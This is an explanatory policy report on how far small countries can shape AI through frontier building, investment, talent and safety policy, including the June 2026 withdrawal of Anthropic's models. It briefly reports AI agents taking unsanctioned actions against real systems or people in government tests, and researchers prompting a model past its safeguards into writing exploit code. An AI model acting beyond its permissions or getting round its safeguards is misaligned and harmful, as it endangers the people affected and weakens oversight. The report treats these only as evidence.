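# Whether small countries can shape AI development: investment, talent, research funding and safety

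## What counts as a small country, as competitiveness and as shaping AI

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Other countries buy these systems, regulate them to some degree and live with their effects. People in AI policy disagree about whether a small, rich country such as Singapore, Norway or Switzerland can also influence how the systems develop. The means under discussion are mostly familiar, such as investing in technology firms, attracting skilled people and paying for research. Governments usually adopt such measures to make their economies competitive, and many of the same governments have committed themselves to safe AI. People also disagree about whether these two aims support each other or conflict.

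Pong Soon Wu, a researcher in Singapore, argues in RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) that small states hosting infrastructure, capital and talent can become indispensable to larger powers and so gain bargaining power. The policy writer Anton Leicht is a prominent sceptic. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that countries without a leading AI company absorb the technology's disruption, capture few of its gains, and would do best to concentrate on how AI is used. The disagreement is partly real, but it also comes from loose use of the words "small", "competitive" and "influence".

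### Frontier models and safe AI

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Because this definition is relative, the set of frontier models changes every few months. Lawmakers prefer a fixed threshold, based on the number of computing operations used in training. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law, sets the threshold at more than $10^{26}$ operations, while the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from $10^{25}$, a tenth as many. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but as training runs grow, models well behind the best will exceed it.

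Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. According to published estimates as of July 2026, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere fall below it, although both train and release general-purpose models.

In this report, safe AI means AI that people build and use so that serious accidents, misuse and loss of human control are unlikely. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down a system, or that the system gets around their oversight. Schwab and colleagues also include systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

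When governments talk about safe or responsible AI, they often include privacy, fairness and respect for human rights. These aims are worthwhile, but a country can pursue all of them in its own hospitals and tax offices without making any frontier model less likely to escape control or help someone build a weapon.

### Small states, small advanced economies and AI middle powers

Small states are the broadest of the three groups. Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded the Forum of Small States at the United Nations in 1992, for countries with fewer than ten million people. Yew, Creasey and colleagues note in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) that some members have since outgrown that limit. The Forum has 108 members at all levels of development, according to *Small States*, by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Members include Burundi, Haiti and Zambia, whose ambassadors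 appear in the Ministry's *Visit to Singapore by Permanent Representatives to the United Nations* (2026). Most of these governments cannot spare billions to invest in AI companies, so a strategy that suits Norway may be useless to them.

A small advanced economy is a high-income country with about ten million people or fewer. The best-known group of these countries is the Small Advanced Economies Initiative, which New Zealand set up in 2011 so that senior officials could exchange views on policy. *Annual Report 2015-2016* (Gluckman, 2016) lists seven members: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Israel, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland, which joined during the year the report covers.

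Norway's absence from that list means little, because the list is not a classification. According to an account by the journalist Richard Harman, quoted in Kiwiblog's *A G7 for small countries* (2017), the founders, Peter Gluckman and David Skilling, set a population limit of ten million, found that only New Zealand, Singapore and Israel qualified outside Europe, and then "somewhat arbitrarily" added Denmark, Finland and Ireland.

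Other writers set a higher population limit. *How a small country can use science diplomacy* counts about twenty small industrialised nations with populations below 20 million. Skilling, in *Into the next decade for small economies*, includes Taiwan, which has 23 million people. Economists also define a small open economy without using population. It trades with the world but is too small to move world prices or interest rates, so it takes them as given. Sceptics see small countries' position in AI similarly. They think Denmark takes frontier AI as given, much as it does the oil price.

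Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy models, through its market, regional influence or regulatory activity. Neither population nor income defines the group, and their twenty cases include India and Germany as well as Singapore. They quote and adapt a narrower usage from Leicht, which covers the "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China. A test of economic advancement would exclude countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, even though both are drafting demanding duties for AI providers.

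A third definition, from Chatham House, covers countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence it. This makes membership depend partly on intention, which is awkward when assessing whether the intention succeeds. The definition by position is better for that purpose, but it requires a country to have "some hold" over deployment, so one cannot cite membership as evidence that middle powers have influence.

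Four hard cases show how much the groups differ. The column on advanced economies uses the International Monetary Fund's April 2026 list, as reproduced in the encyclopaedia entry *Advanced economy*. Taiwan's population figure comes from BNP Paribas; the other three are approximate.

| | Population | Advanced economy (IMF) | In the Initiative, 2016 | Among the cases of Schwab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
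| Netherlands | about 18 million | Yes | No | Only through the EU |
| United Arab Emirates | about 11 million | No | No | Yes |
| Israel | about 10 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | 23 million | Yes | No | Yes |

Israel is a small advanced economy by any reasonable definition, although its population, like Sweden's, has reached the limit of about ten million. The Emirates are rich and only slightly over the limit, and Skilling's *Making your own luck* treats them as a small-economy hub alongside Singapore, but the IMF does not class them as advanced. The Netherlands and Taiwan are too large to count as small under the usual definition.

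The exact cut-off matters less than what each case can show. Taiwan makes advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories need. If either influences an AI company, that is evidence of the power of a scarce supplier, which Norway or New Zealand cannot acquire through government spending alone. The Emirates are a more useful comparison for Norway in one respect, since both have large state-owned investment funds and the Emirates' experience can help show what that money can buy.

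### Competitiveness, and Krugman's objection

National competitiveness has one fairly precise meaning, which is productivity, or the value of what a country produces per hour of work. Productivity largely determines what a country can pay its workers and spend on public services. National competitiveness policy aims to raise productivity and to make the country attractive to firms, capital and skilled people. The second aim does not follow from the first, which is the basis of a famous objection by the economist Paul Krugman.

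In a 1994 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, "Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession", Krugman argued that countries do not compete as firms do. A country does not go out of business, as a firm does when it cannot pay its suppliers and workers. Coca-Cola's gain is mostly Pepsi's loss, but countries are each other's customers and suppliers, so one country's growth tends to help the rest. Exports were then only about a tenth of American output, so American living standards depended overwhelmingly on productivity at home and hardly at all on productivity relative to Japan's. Krugman feared that leaders who thought countries competed like firms would waste money on favoured industries and drift towards protectionism.

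Krugman's critics, including Lester Thurow and Clyde Prestowitz, replied in the same journal that countries do compete for high-wage industries. Their argument is stronger for a small country than for the United States. Skilling puts the share of multinational companies in Ireland's value added at about 45 percent. Ireland does compete with other countries for mobile firms, since a regional headquarters that goes to Dublin does not go to Amsterdam, and a few such decisions visibly change Ireland's national income. Krugman's argument still holds in part, because Ireland gains from a productive Netherlands, and an office that comes only because of a subsidy may cost more than it brings in.

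A government that says it wants to be competitive in AI might mean either of two things. It might want its hospitals, banks and factories to use AI well, which doesn't require lenient rules for the companies that train frontier models. Or it might want those companies, their investors and their staff to settle in the country, which gives it a motive to offer them lighter rules than its neighbours do. When governments adjust their rules to compete in this way, economists call it regulatory competition. If competitiveness works against safety, the second aim is more likely to be the cause.

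Published rankings do not separate competitiveness from shaping AI. The best-known ranking comes from IMD, a business school in Switzerland. AIA's *IMD Names Denmark As World's Most Competitive Economy in 2023* (2023) lists the top five, out of 64, as Denmark, Ireland, Switzerland, Singapore and the Netherlands. None of the five is home to a frontier developer. Jeon (2025), in *Rethinking Competitiveness in the Age of AI*, compared IMD's scores with three indices of national AI capability and found a close relation. The regression models accounted for 52 to 61 percent of the variation in competitiveness between countries, with infrastructure and research capacity as the main predictors. This correlation does not show that AI makes countries competitive, because rich, well-governed countries with good universities would score highly on both kinds of index even if AI had not yet added anything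 to their output.

### Five things that "shaping AI" can mean

The claim that a country "shapes AI" could refer to at least five outcomes:

1. How fast frontier models advance.
2. Who builds them: which companies, in which countries, under whose ownership.
3. How safely developers build them, including what tests they run and what they do when a test goes badly.
4. On what terms developers release them: to which customers and countries, at what price, with what safeguards, and whether outsiders can download the model itself.
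5. How people and institutions use them at home.

Most of the examples small countries can cite belong under the fifth heading. RSIS describes a Singaporean strategy, backed by more than S$1 billion, that aims to triple the country's AI workforce to 15,000 and spread AI among smaller firms. Finland hosts one of the world's fastest supercomputers for research, and Estonia has built AI into its cyber defences. These programmes may be excellent policy, but the frontier models of 2026 would probably be much the same if all of them had failed.

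The fourth outcome is where dependence does harm. RSIS quotes an AI developer in the region who asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" A country can partly protect itself by keeping its own models or dealing with several suppliers. This protection is worth having, but it is not the same as changing the supplier's terms.

The outcomes can also conflict. Funding a frontier developer that takes safety seriously might improve the third outcome while speeding up the first, which people who think the field is already moving too fast would count as a harm. Influence is therefore not an achievement in itself, since a small country could have a real effect on AI that it later regrets.

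### Counterfactual influence

In this report, a country's influence on each outcome means its counterfactual influence, $Y_1 - Y_0$, where $Y_1$ is the outcome with the country's policy and $Y_0$ is what the outcome would have been without it. Nobody observes $Y_0$, so every claim of influence depends on an argument about what other people would have done.

A made-up example shows how much that argument can matter. A government pays the salaries of fifty AI safety researchers, forty of whom would otherwise have done the same work with a foundation's money. The government can announce that it funds fifty researchers, but it has directly added only ten. The foundation can now spend the forty salaries it saved on something else. The same government programme therefore adds fifty researchers in total if the foundation hires forty more for AI safety, but only ten if it spends the money on something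 other than AI safety.

A country can host a developer's office but have no say in the company's decisions. Ireland is the obvious model, since Google, Meta and Microsoft all base AI research and development in Dublin, according to RSIS. If a frontier developer opened an office there while managers in California decided what to train, how to test it and when to release it, Ireland would gain jobs, tax revenue and people with useful experience, but would have almost no influence on the first four outcomes. Had Ireland been less welcoming, the office would presumably have gone to London or Zurich, and the company would have trained the same model, run the same tests and released it at about the same time.

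Hosting may still matter in two ways. First, a country can influence AI development without having a say in it. If it offers electricity or tax terms that a developer could not find elsewhere, it may speed up frontier AI development even if no one in its government intended to. Second, a host might gain leverage, meaning the ability to make the company change course by granting or withholding something it needs. RSIS has this in mind when it claims that deeper entrenchment brings greater bargaining power. The claim is plausible for assets that are slow to replace, such as Singapore's 70-odd data centres and more than 25 subsea cables, but much weaker for an office, which can move.

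Small countries can also depend on the companies that depend on them. Irish corporate tax revenue grew almost three and a half times between 2019 and 2024 because of payments from American multinationals, and Skilling thinks Ireland urgently needs to reduce this exposure. A government in that position would think hard before threatening its largest taxpayers over a safety test, and leverage it cannot risk using does not add to its counterfactual influence.

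### The instruments

Small countries have several options, each meant to affect a different mix of the five outcomes. The most direct is to build a frontier model at home, which would change who builds these models, but cost is the main obstacle. A government can also invest in other people's companies, either through venture capital funds, which buy shares in many young firms and expect a few large successes to cover the losses from failures, or through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Shareholders can sometimes influence how a company behaves, so investment might affect safety as well as ownership.

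Talent policy covers visas, salaries, university posts and other measures that attract or keep skilled people. Its effect on safety depends on what those people work on and what they would have worked on elsewhere. The type of work matters even more for research funding. Safety research makes AI systems more reliable and controllable, capability research makes them more powerful, and some projects do both. A government can also fund evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, if developers give the testers access.

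The remaining instruments depend less on money. A country can set conditions for selling AI in its market, alone or as part of a bloc such as the European Union. A few countries can restrict supplies that AI developers need. Any country can try diplomacy, and a small state's lack of power sometimes helps there, because neither the United States nor China has much reason to fear it.

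## Whether a small country can build at the frontier

A government that owned a frontier developer could decide how to test a model, whom to sell it to and when to hold it back. No other instrument would give a small country so much say over AI. Most people who have looked at the costs think no small country can build at the frontier, more because of how fast the costs are growing than how large they are today.

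### The scale argument

Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, lists what a developer needs to stay at the frontier and concludes that every country except the United States and China falls short. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A frontier developer needs capital, energy, chips and skilled people, and it needs revenue to pay for the next model.
2. The amounts it needs keep rising.
3. A small country cannot supply all five.
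4. No cheaper route leads to the frontier.

The evidence for rising costs is good, though the figures are estimates. Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, collected them in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Training a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projections for late 2027 run from $1 billion to $3 billion. The hardware and energy cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and about 3.5 a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 AI processors, the usual unit for frontier work, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion.

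American companies control nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute, China has 15 percent and Europe 5 percent, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from the United States or China.

Consider a made-up country with a GDP of $500 billion, roughly the size of Norway's economy, whose government spends 1 percent of GDP on AI. That is a huge commitment for one technology, and it yields $5 billion a year. By a Financial Times count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. The country's budget is therefore about 0.7 percent of theirs:

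$$\frac{0.01 \times 500}{725} \approx 0.007$$

This comparison is a little unfair, because much of the companies' investment goes into serving customers rather than training. A budget of $5 billion looks ample for a single training run now, but may not be enough for later models. If a run costs $500 million in 2026 and the cost rises by a factor of 2.4 each year, one run will cost the entire $5 billion in a little over two and a half years. If the cost rises by a factor of 3.5 each year, that will take less than two years. The run also needs a cluster, and one with 100,000 processors costs about a year's budget, not counting researchers' pay. Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has about 550,000 processors.

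### Whether there is a cheaper route

The best objection to the scale argument is that any given level of AI ability quickly becomes cheap to reach. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost a few million in 2026. The OECD.AI post cites China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral as developers that came close to the leaders while spending less.

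Unfortunately for the small country, the leaders benefit from better algorithms too. Suppose that improvements reach everyone at once, that the country's budget stays constant and that only spending separates it from the leaders. Let $a$ be the yearly gain in efficiency, which is $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$ for a halving every eight months, and let $g$ be the yearly growth in the leaders' spending on a training run. The country's effective compute then grows by a factor of $a$ each year and the leaders' by $ga$. Each year, the country's lag behind them grows by

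$$\frac{\ln g}{\ln g + \ln a}$$

years. With $g = 2.4$ this is 0.46, and with $g = 3.5$ it is 0.55. A country that starts one year behind will be about three years behind after four years, even though its own models improve all the time. If shortages of power and capital slow the leaders' spending, as Woodward and Rogoyski think they may, the country will fall behind more slowly.

Some people hope instead for a new method that needs far less compute. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), recommends that Europe and its partners bet on alternatives such as AI for robotics. Leicht replies that more compute also makes it easier to find new methods, and that the leading companies have repeatedly introduced new methods without losing their lead. ECFR partly agrees, because it expects any method that needs less compute to keep improving with scale, and so to need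 large data centres too. A breakthrough is possible, but a small country would have to make it and then stay ahead of richer companies that copied it.

### Which inputs are missing

The third premise is true of nearly every small country, but for different reasons. Norway has plentiful hydropower and a sovereign wealth fund worth roughly $2 trillion, so capital and energy need not be obstacles. Revenue would be harder. If all six million residents paid $20 a month for a national model, the developer would earn $1.44 billion a year, which might pay for one training run in 2027. It would have to sell abroad, where it would compete with companies that have better products.

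A new project might also fail to attract researchers. The OECD.AI post counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who grew up elsewhere and now work in California, so it does not show how many the project could hire.

The United Arab Emirates has come closest to testing whether money is enough. Its economy is about the size of the made-up country's, but it has reportedly put some $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, nearly thirty times the made-up country's annual budget. It has produced Falcon, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but it still has no frontier developer. This is fairly strong evidence that capital and energy are not enough, although the test was incomplete because the Emirates chose to partner with American companies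 rather than compete with them.

A country must also keep the AI companies it develops. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now calls the deal a cautionary tale, though many in Britain took it as a compliment at the time.

### What small countries have built instead

Singapore first trained its own language models from scratch, then switched to adapting foreign ones. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, as part of an effort to which the government committed S$70 million in 2023. The larger of the first versions had seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and took 22 days to train on 256 Nvidia processors rented from Amazon. In 2024 AI Singapore began taking open-weight models from Meta and Google and training them further on regional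 languages, and in late 2025 it added a version built on Alibaba's Qwen.

The change made sense because an adapted open-weight model starts with all the ability that its foreign developer paid for, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting one to a national language at a few million dollars. Singapore still depends on foreign companies for each new generation of base model, but nobody can take back the weights it has already downloaded.

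Switzerland did train a large model from nothing. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and published its training data and methods as well as its weights. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

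$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6 \times 10^{24}$$

Training Apertus took about a sixteenth of the $10^{26}$ operations that California law sets as the threshold for a frontier model. Apertus is valuable to researchers because they can inspect every stage of its development. The computer that trained it is publicly owned, although its processors are American.

Data centres in the Nordic countries are larger, but the host countries control less of what runs in them. Google owns one at Hamina in Finland and Meta owns one at Luleå in Sweden, and each company decides how to use its own. Near Narvik in Norway, the Norwegian group Aker and the British company Nscale announced a site in 2025 for 100,000 Nvidia processors, enough for a frontier training cluster. They named OpenAI as its first customer, and Microsoft soon agreed to rent capacity there for about $6.2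 billion. Aker owns half of the site, which uses Norwegian electricity, but the American customers decide what to run on it.

A host still has some bargaining power because developers care about speed. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and quick access to power matters more than cheap energy or low taxes. A host that closed a site of that size for a year could cause roughly the same loss, which is substantial but less than a thousandth of what the four largest investors planned to spend in 2026.

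In an explicit bargain, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. Most national programmes involve some similar dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The think tank concludes that a government that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly replaces one form of dependence on the United States with another.

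Singapore's many data centres gave it little protection from US export controls. A US rule introduced in November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, because Washington fears that the chips will end up in China. The rule excludes qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore import chips more easily than a Singaporean one. The rule also applies to machines already in place. A foreign data centre needs American permission if it starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

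Leicht worries about a different risk of national models. A government that has spent a few hundred million on a domestic developer may keep waiting for it to catch up, and may push its own offices and firms to use an inferior product. SEA-LION and Apertus carry less of this risk, since both are cheap and neither needs protection from foreign competitors to be useful.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

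On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

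On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Its older models stayed available.

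The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit, though it ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result.

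The legal basis was also new. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. This time it used an "is informed" letter, which binds a single company immediately and without public consultation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, casts doubt on whether a user who sends a question and receives an answer has received an export, since the user never sees the model's weights. The letter relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but it covered every foreign national.

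On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warning of new bypasses and computing power for government tests.

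Foreign governments had no part in this. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, concludes that Washington cut off its allies as a side effect of a domestic dispute, without seriously considering them. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, agrees that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and is less alarmed by it. But the government's intent makes little difference to a hospital or ministry that loses a model it relies on.

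The episode is weaker evidence of large losses, because the models had been on sale for only three days and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued at the time that other models could do most European work about as well. The same article correctly predicted that access would return, partly because the order also locked out foreign staff whom American developers need. The control did so much harm to the United States because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. Once developers can check nationality, a government could keep foreigners out for much longer with less harm to its own economy. The partial release of Mythos, to American institutions first, was a step in that direction. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still keeping the most powerful models from allies.

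Politicians in France and the Netherlands responded by calling for AI of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this reaction with Europe's decision to build the Galileo satellite navigation system, which it made partly because the United States, though a close ally, might deny it the GPS signal. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives other cases, including encryption and night-vision equipment, in which strict American controls drove buyers to other suppliers.

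### Buying cheaper forms of control

Woodward and Rogoyski think that training frontier models is the wrong goal for a dependent country. They propose a strategy in layers, so that the loss of a foreign model would reduce what the country can do without bringing it to a halt. The layers that need money are cheap beside a frontier programme:

| What the country buys | Indicative cost | What it guards against |
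|---|---|---|
| Data centres under domestic control, running open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign model |
| Legal control over data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | A few million dollars per model | Neglect by the world market |
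| Independent testing, and people able to run and adapt systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is on offer |

The made-up country could spend $300 million on data centres, $50 million on testing and staff, and $5 million on each of ten national models. The total, $400 million, is 8 percent of one year's AI budget.

Alongside these purchases, Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate access as they negotiate energy supplies, seeking published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably one under American and one under Chinese jurisdiction, keeping an open-weight model in reserve, and regularly practising switching between them. They also want small countries to pool computing facilities with their neighbours and train more people. Finally, they recommend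 keeping up ordinary cyber security, because AI-assisted attackers still mostly get in through unpatched software and weak passwords.

Open-weight models are a better reserve than they used to be. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. But Moonshot advises running it on at least 64 processors together, so a country needs suitable machines as well as the stored weights. The supply of new open models is also uncertain. The American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models that same month, and the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing them.

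Negotiated guarantees look like the weakest layer. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that decades of alliance did not persuade Europe to trust American assurances about GPS, and an assurance about AI would also have to bind private companies. Leicht adds that a country cannot stockpile AI services, since each answer uses computing power when someone asks. A supplier short of chips could serve its domestic customers first. Leicht recommends spreading purchases over several providers and locations, and keeping fully domestic systems only for national security, because a country that ran its whole economy on its own models and machines would ruin itself.

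Apart from independent testing, these layers protect a country without changing what developers do.

### Building one together

A group of countries might be able to afford a frontier developer even if no small country can do so alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) sets out such a plan, and the OECD.AI post summarises the economics. Training a model is a large one-time expense, so countries could share it and then each run the model on their own machines, under their own laws, without depending on another member for daily access. ECFR proposes a similar "club" of the EU and countries such as Canada, India and Japan, which would do joint research and give one another access to their data centres.

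Both plans draw on small facilities that Europe already intends to build. The five planned "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 processors each, for a total slightly below that of Colossus 2 alone, and they would be spread across five sites. Leicht puts the real price far higher. According to his interviewer, Tom Reed, he estimates that an allied frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

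Even that cost is affordable if enough countries share it. Leicht thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, whose combined GDP is about $25 trillion. The project would cost 0.5 percent of that, or $125 billion a year. The made-up country's share would be $2.5 billion a year, half of an AI budget that is too small for it to build at the frontier alone. So pooling answers the part of the scale argument about capital.

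Speed is a harder problem. The OECD.AI post cites three precedents: the physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the fusion project ITER. CERN had no commercial rivals doubling their spending every year. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor has yet to run. At Leicht's rate, a two-year dispute over where to put the data centres would add $400 billion to the cost.

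The United States could also make the project fail. Leicht expects Washington to offer individual members investment and exemptions from export controls if they leave, so he wants members to commit most of their money, staff and computing capacity irrevocably at the start. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. The project would probably also run on American-designed chips, which Washington already licenses.

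Small countries would have a minor part. Leicht mentions Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand only as candidates for cooperation after the main members have agreed. Their influence would depend on the voting rule. At CERN each member state has one vote, so Norway's counts as much as Germany's. A project that weighted votes by contribution would give the made-up country 2 percent of the vote.

Leicht himself prefers that allies trade what they do well for access to American models, and he doubts that the joint project will happen. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj argues that Leicht's essay risks becoming a case for doing nothing, because it dismisses every smaller effort as self-deception. The criticism is fair if the aim is resilience, which a country can buy in small amounts. It is weaker against Leicht's main point, that a project with a tenth of the money would not produce a tenth of a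 frontier model.

Even a successful project might not make AI safer. It would add another competitor, and in the best-known formal model of an AI race, more competitors generally mean more danger. ECFR proposes that the club start with development and leave governance for later, since most of the likely members care more about innovation. The OECD.AI post, however, suggests that a public project could put reliability ahead of matching every benchmark.

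A project that never caught up could do harm too. In an interview that traeai reproduces, Leicht considers an allied developer that stays four months behind the Americans and publishes its models. American defenders would have four months to prepare for each new dangerous ability before it was available to every terrorist. The project could avoid this by keeping its weights private and delaying any model that failed its tests. But its members would have paid $500 billion to escape dependence on foreign models, and each delay would prolong that dependence.

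## Venture capital as a national policy

Few governments can pay for a frontier developer, but many can help private investors start smaller AI companies, usually through venture capital. According to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), AI companies received $258.7 billion of the $427.1 billion that venture investors spent worldwide in 2025. Their share of 61 percent was about twice what it had been in 2022. A government that enlarges its venture capital industry will therefore probably get more AI companies, even if it has no AI policy. Whether it also gains influence over frontier models depends on how venture funds make money and on what happens to the best companies they back.

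### How a venture fund works

A venture fund collects money from pension funds, insurers, universities, rich families and sometimes governments. A firm of managers decides which start-ups to buy shares in, and its partners often sit on the start-ups' boards. The fund usually lasts about ten years. The managers spend roughly the first half buying and the second half selling, because they have to give the money back at the end. Start-ups rarely pay dividends, so the fund makes its money from an "exit", when a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists its shares on a stock exchange.

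Most venture capital investments do worse than hoped. A hypothetical $100 million fund that charges its investors 2 percent a year for ten years has $80 million left to invest, and puts $4 million into each of twenty companies.

| Result | Companies | Fund receives from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10 | nothing | nothing |
| Money back | 6 | $4 million | $24 million |
| Three times the money | 3 | $12 million | $36 million |
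| Forty times the money | 1 | $160 million | $160 million |

The fund receives $220 million. Managers commonly keep a fifth of the profit, here $24 million, which leaves $196 million for the investors. If the average dollar stays in the fund for six years, the investors earn about 12 percent a year. That is close to the 13 percent that Israeli funds have earned over the past ten to fifteen years, according to the OECD's *Benchmarking government support for venture capital*. Without the one big success, the investors would get back only $60 million of their $100 million.

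If the fund still owns a fifth of its successful company when it sells, the whole company must be worth $800 million. Few buyers in a small country can pay that much, and the local stock exchange may be too small for a listing of that size. The managers can't wait long for a domestic buyer because the fund is nearing its end. A venture policy that works as intended will therefore often end in a sale to foreigners.

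### How governments enlarge it

A government can match private investment in privately managed funds, as Britain did through its Innovation Investment Fund. It can offer tax relief, as Canada did for people who bought shares in funds sponsored by trade unions. It can own a fund outright, like Singapore's EDBI. It can also change the rules on what pension funds may hold. In 1979 the US Department of Labor told pension managers that a risky investment could be prudent as part of a diversified portfolio, and pension money became a main source of American venture capital.

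Governments launched 755 national programmes to support venture capital between 2010 and 2019, according to a count cited in *Essays on Finance and Entrepreneurship in a Global Venture Capital Landscape* (Weik, 2023). Their combined budgets came to $156 billion a year, about as much as the private venture capital industry provided.

### Israel's Yozma programme

Israel started Yozma, the program other governments most want to repeat, in 1993 because inventions from its universities were not reaching the market. The government put up $100 million. It invested $20 million directly in start-ups and up to $80 million in ten new private funds, according to the Global Entrepreneurship Network. Each fund had to include Israeli managers, a foreign venture capital firm and an Israeli bank or investment company. The state supplied 40 percent of the money, or $8 million in a typical $20 million fund.

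The private partners also received a five-year option to buy the state's share at cost plus interest. Suppose a fund of $20 million tripled in value. Without the option, private partners with a 60 percent share would have $36 million, three times their investment. If they bought out the state for its $8 million plus 5 percent interest a year, about $10 million in total, they would keep $50 million, more than four times their investment. If the fund failed, they would still lose their own money. An earlier Israeli scheme, Inbal, instead guaranteed up to 70 percent of a fund's losses, according to *Yozma*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Such a guarantee gives managers less reason to choose companies carefully.

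In most of the ten funds the partners bought the state out, and by 2000 Israeli venture capital was almost entirely private. According to Envisioning's *Yozma, the venture capital catalyst*, in 2002 Israel had 131 venture funds managing about $10 billion, a hundred times the original public money. Yozma was not the only cause of this growth. Hundreds of thousands of immigrants, many of them engineers, were arriving from the former Soviet Union, and technology shares were rising everywhere. The ten funds opened over three years from 1993, so their five-year buyout options expired between about 1998 and 2001, around the peak of the boom.

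This probably explains much of why copies of Yozma have often disappointed. Any government can write the 40 percent stake and the option into a contract, but it is much harder to find a stock of good research that lacks only money, or experienced foreign investors who want to come. The option is worth nothing unless the fund succeeds, so it does little in a country where start-ups have nobody to sell to. A government that drops the foreign partner to keep the programme national loses the investor who was supposed to teach the local managers.

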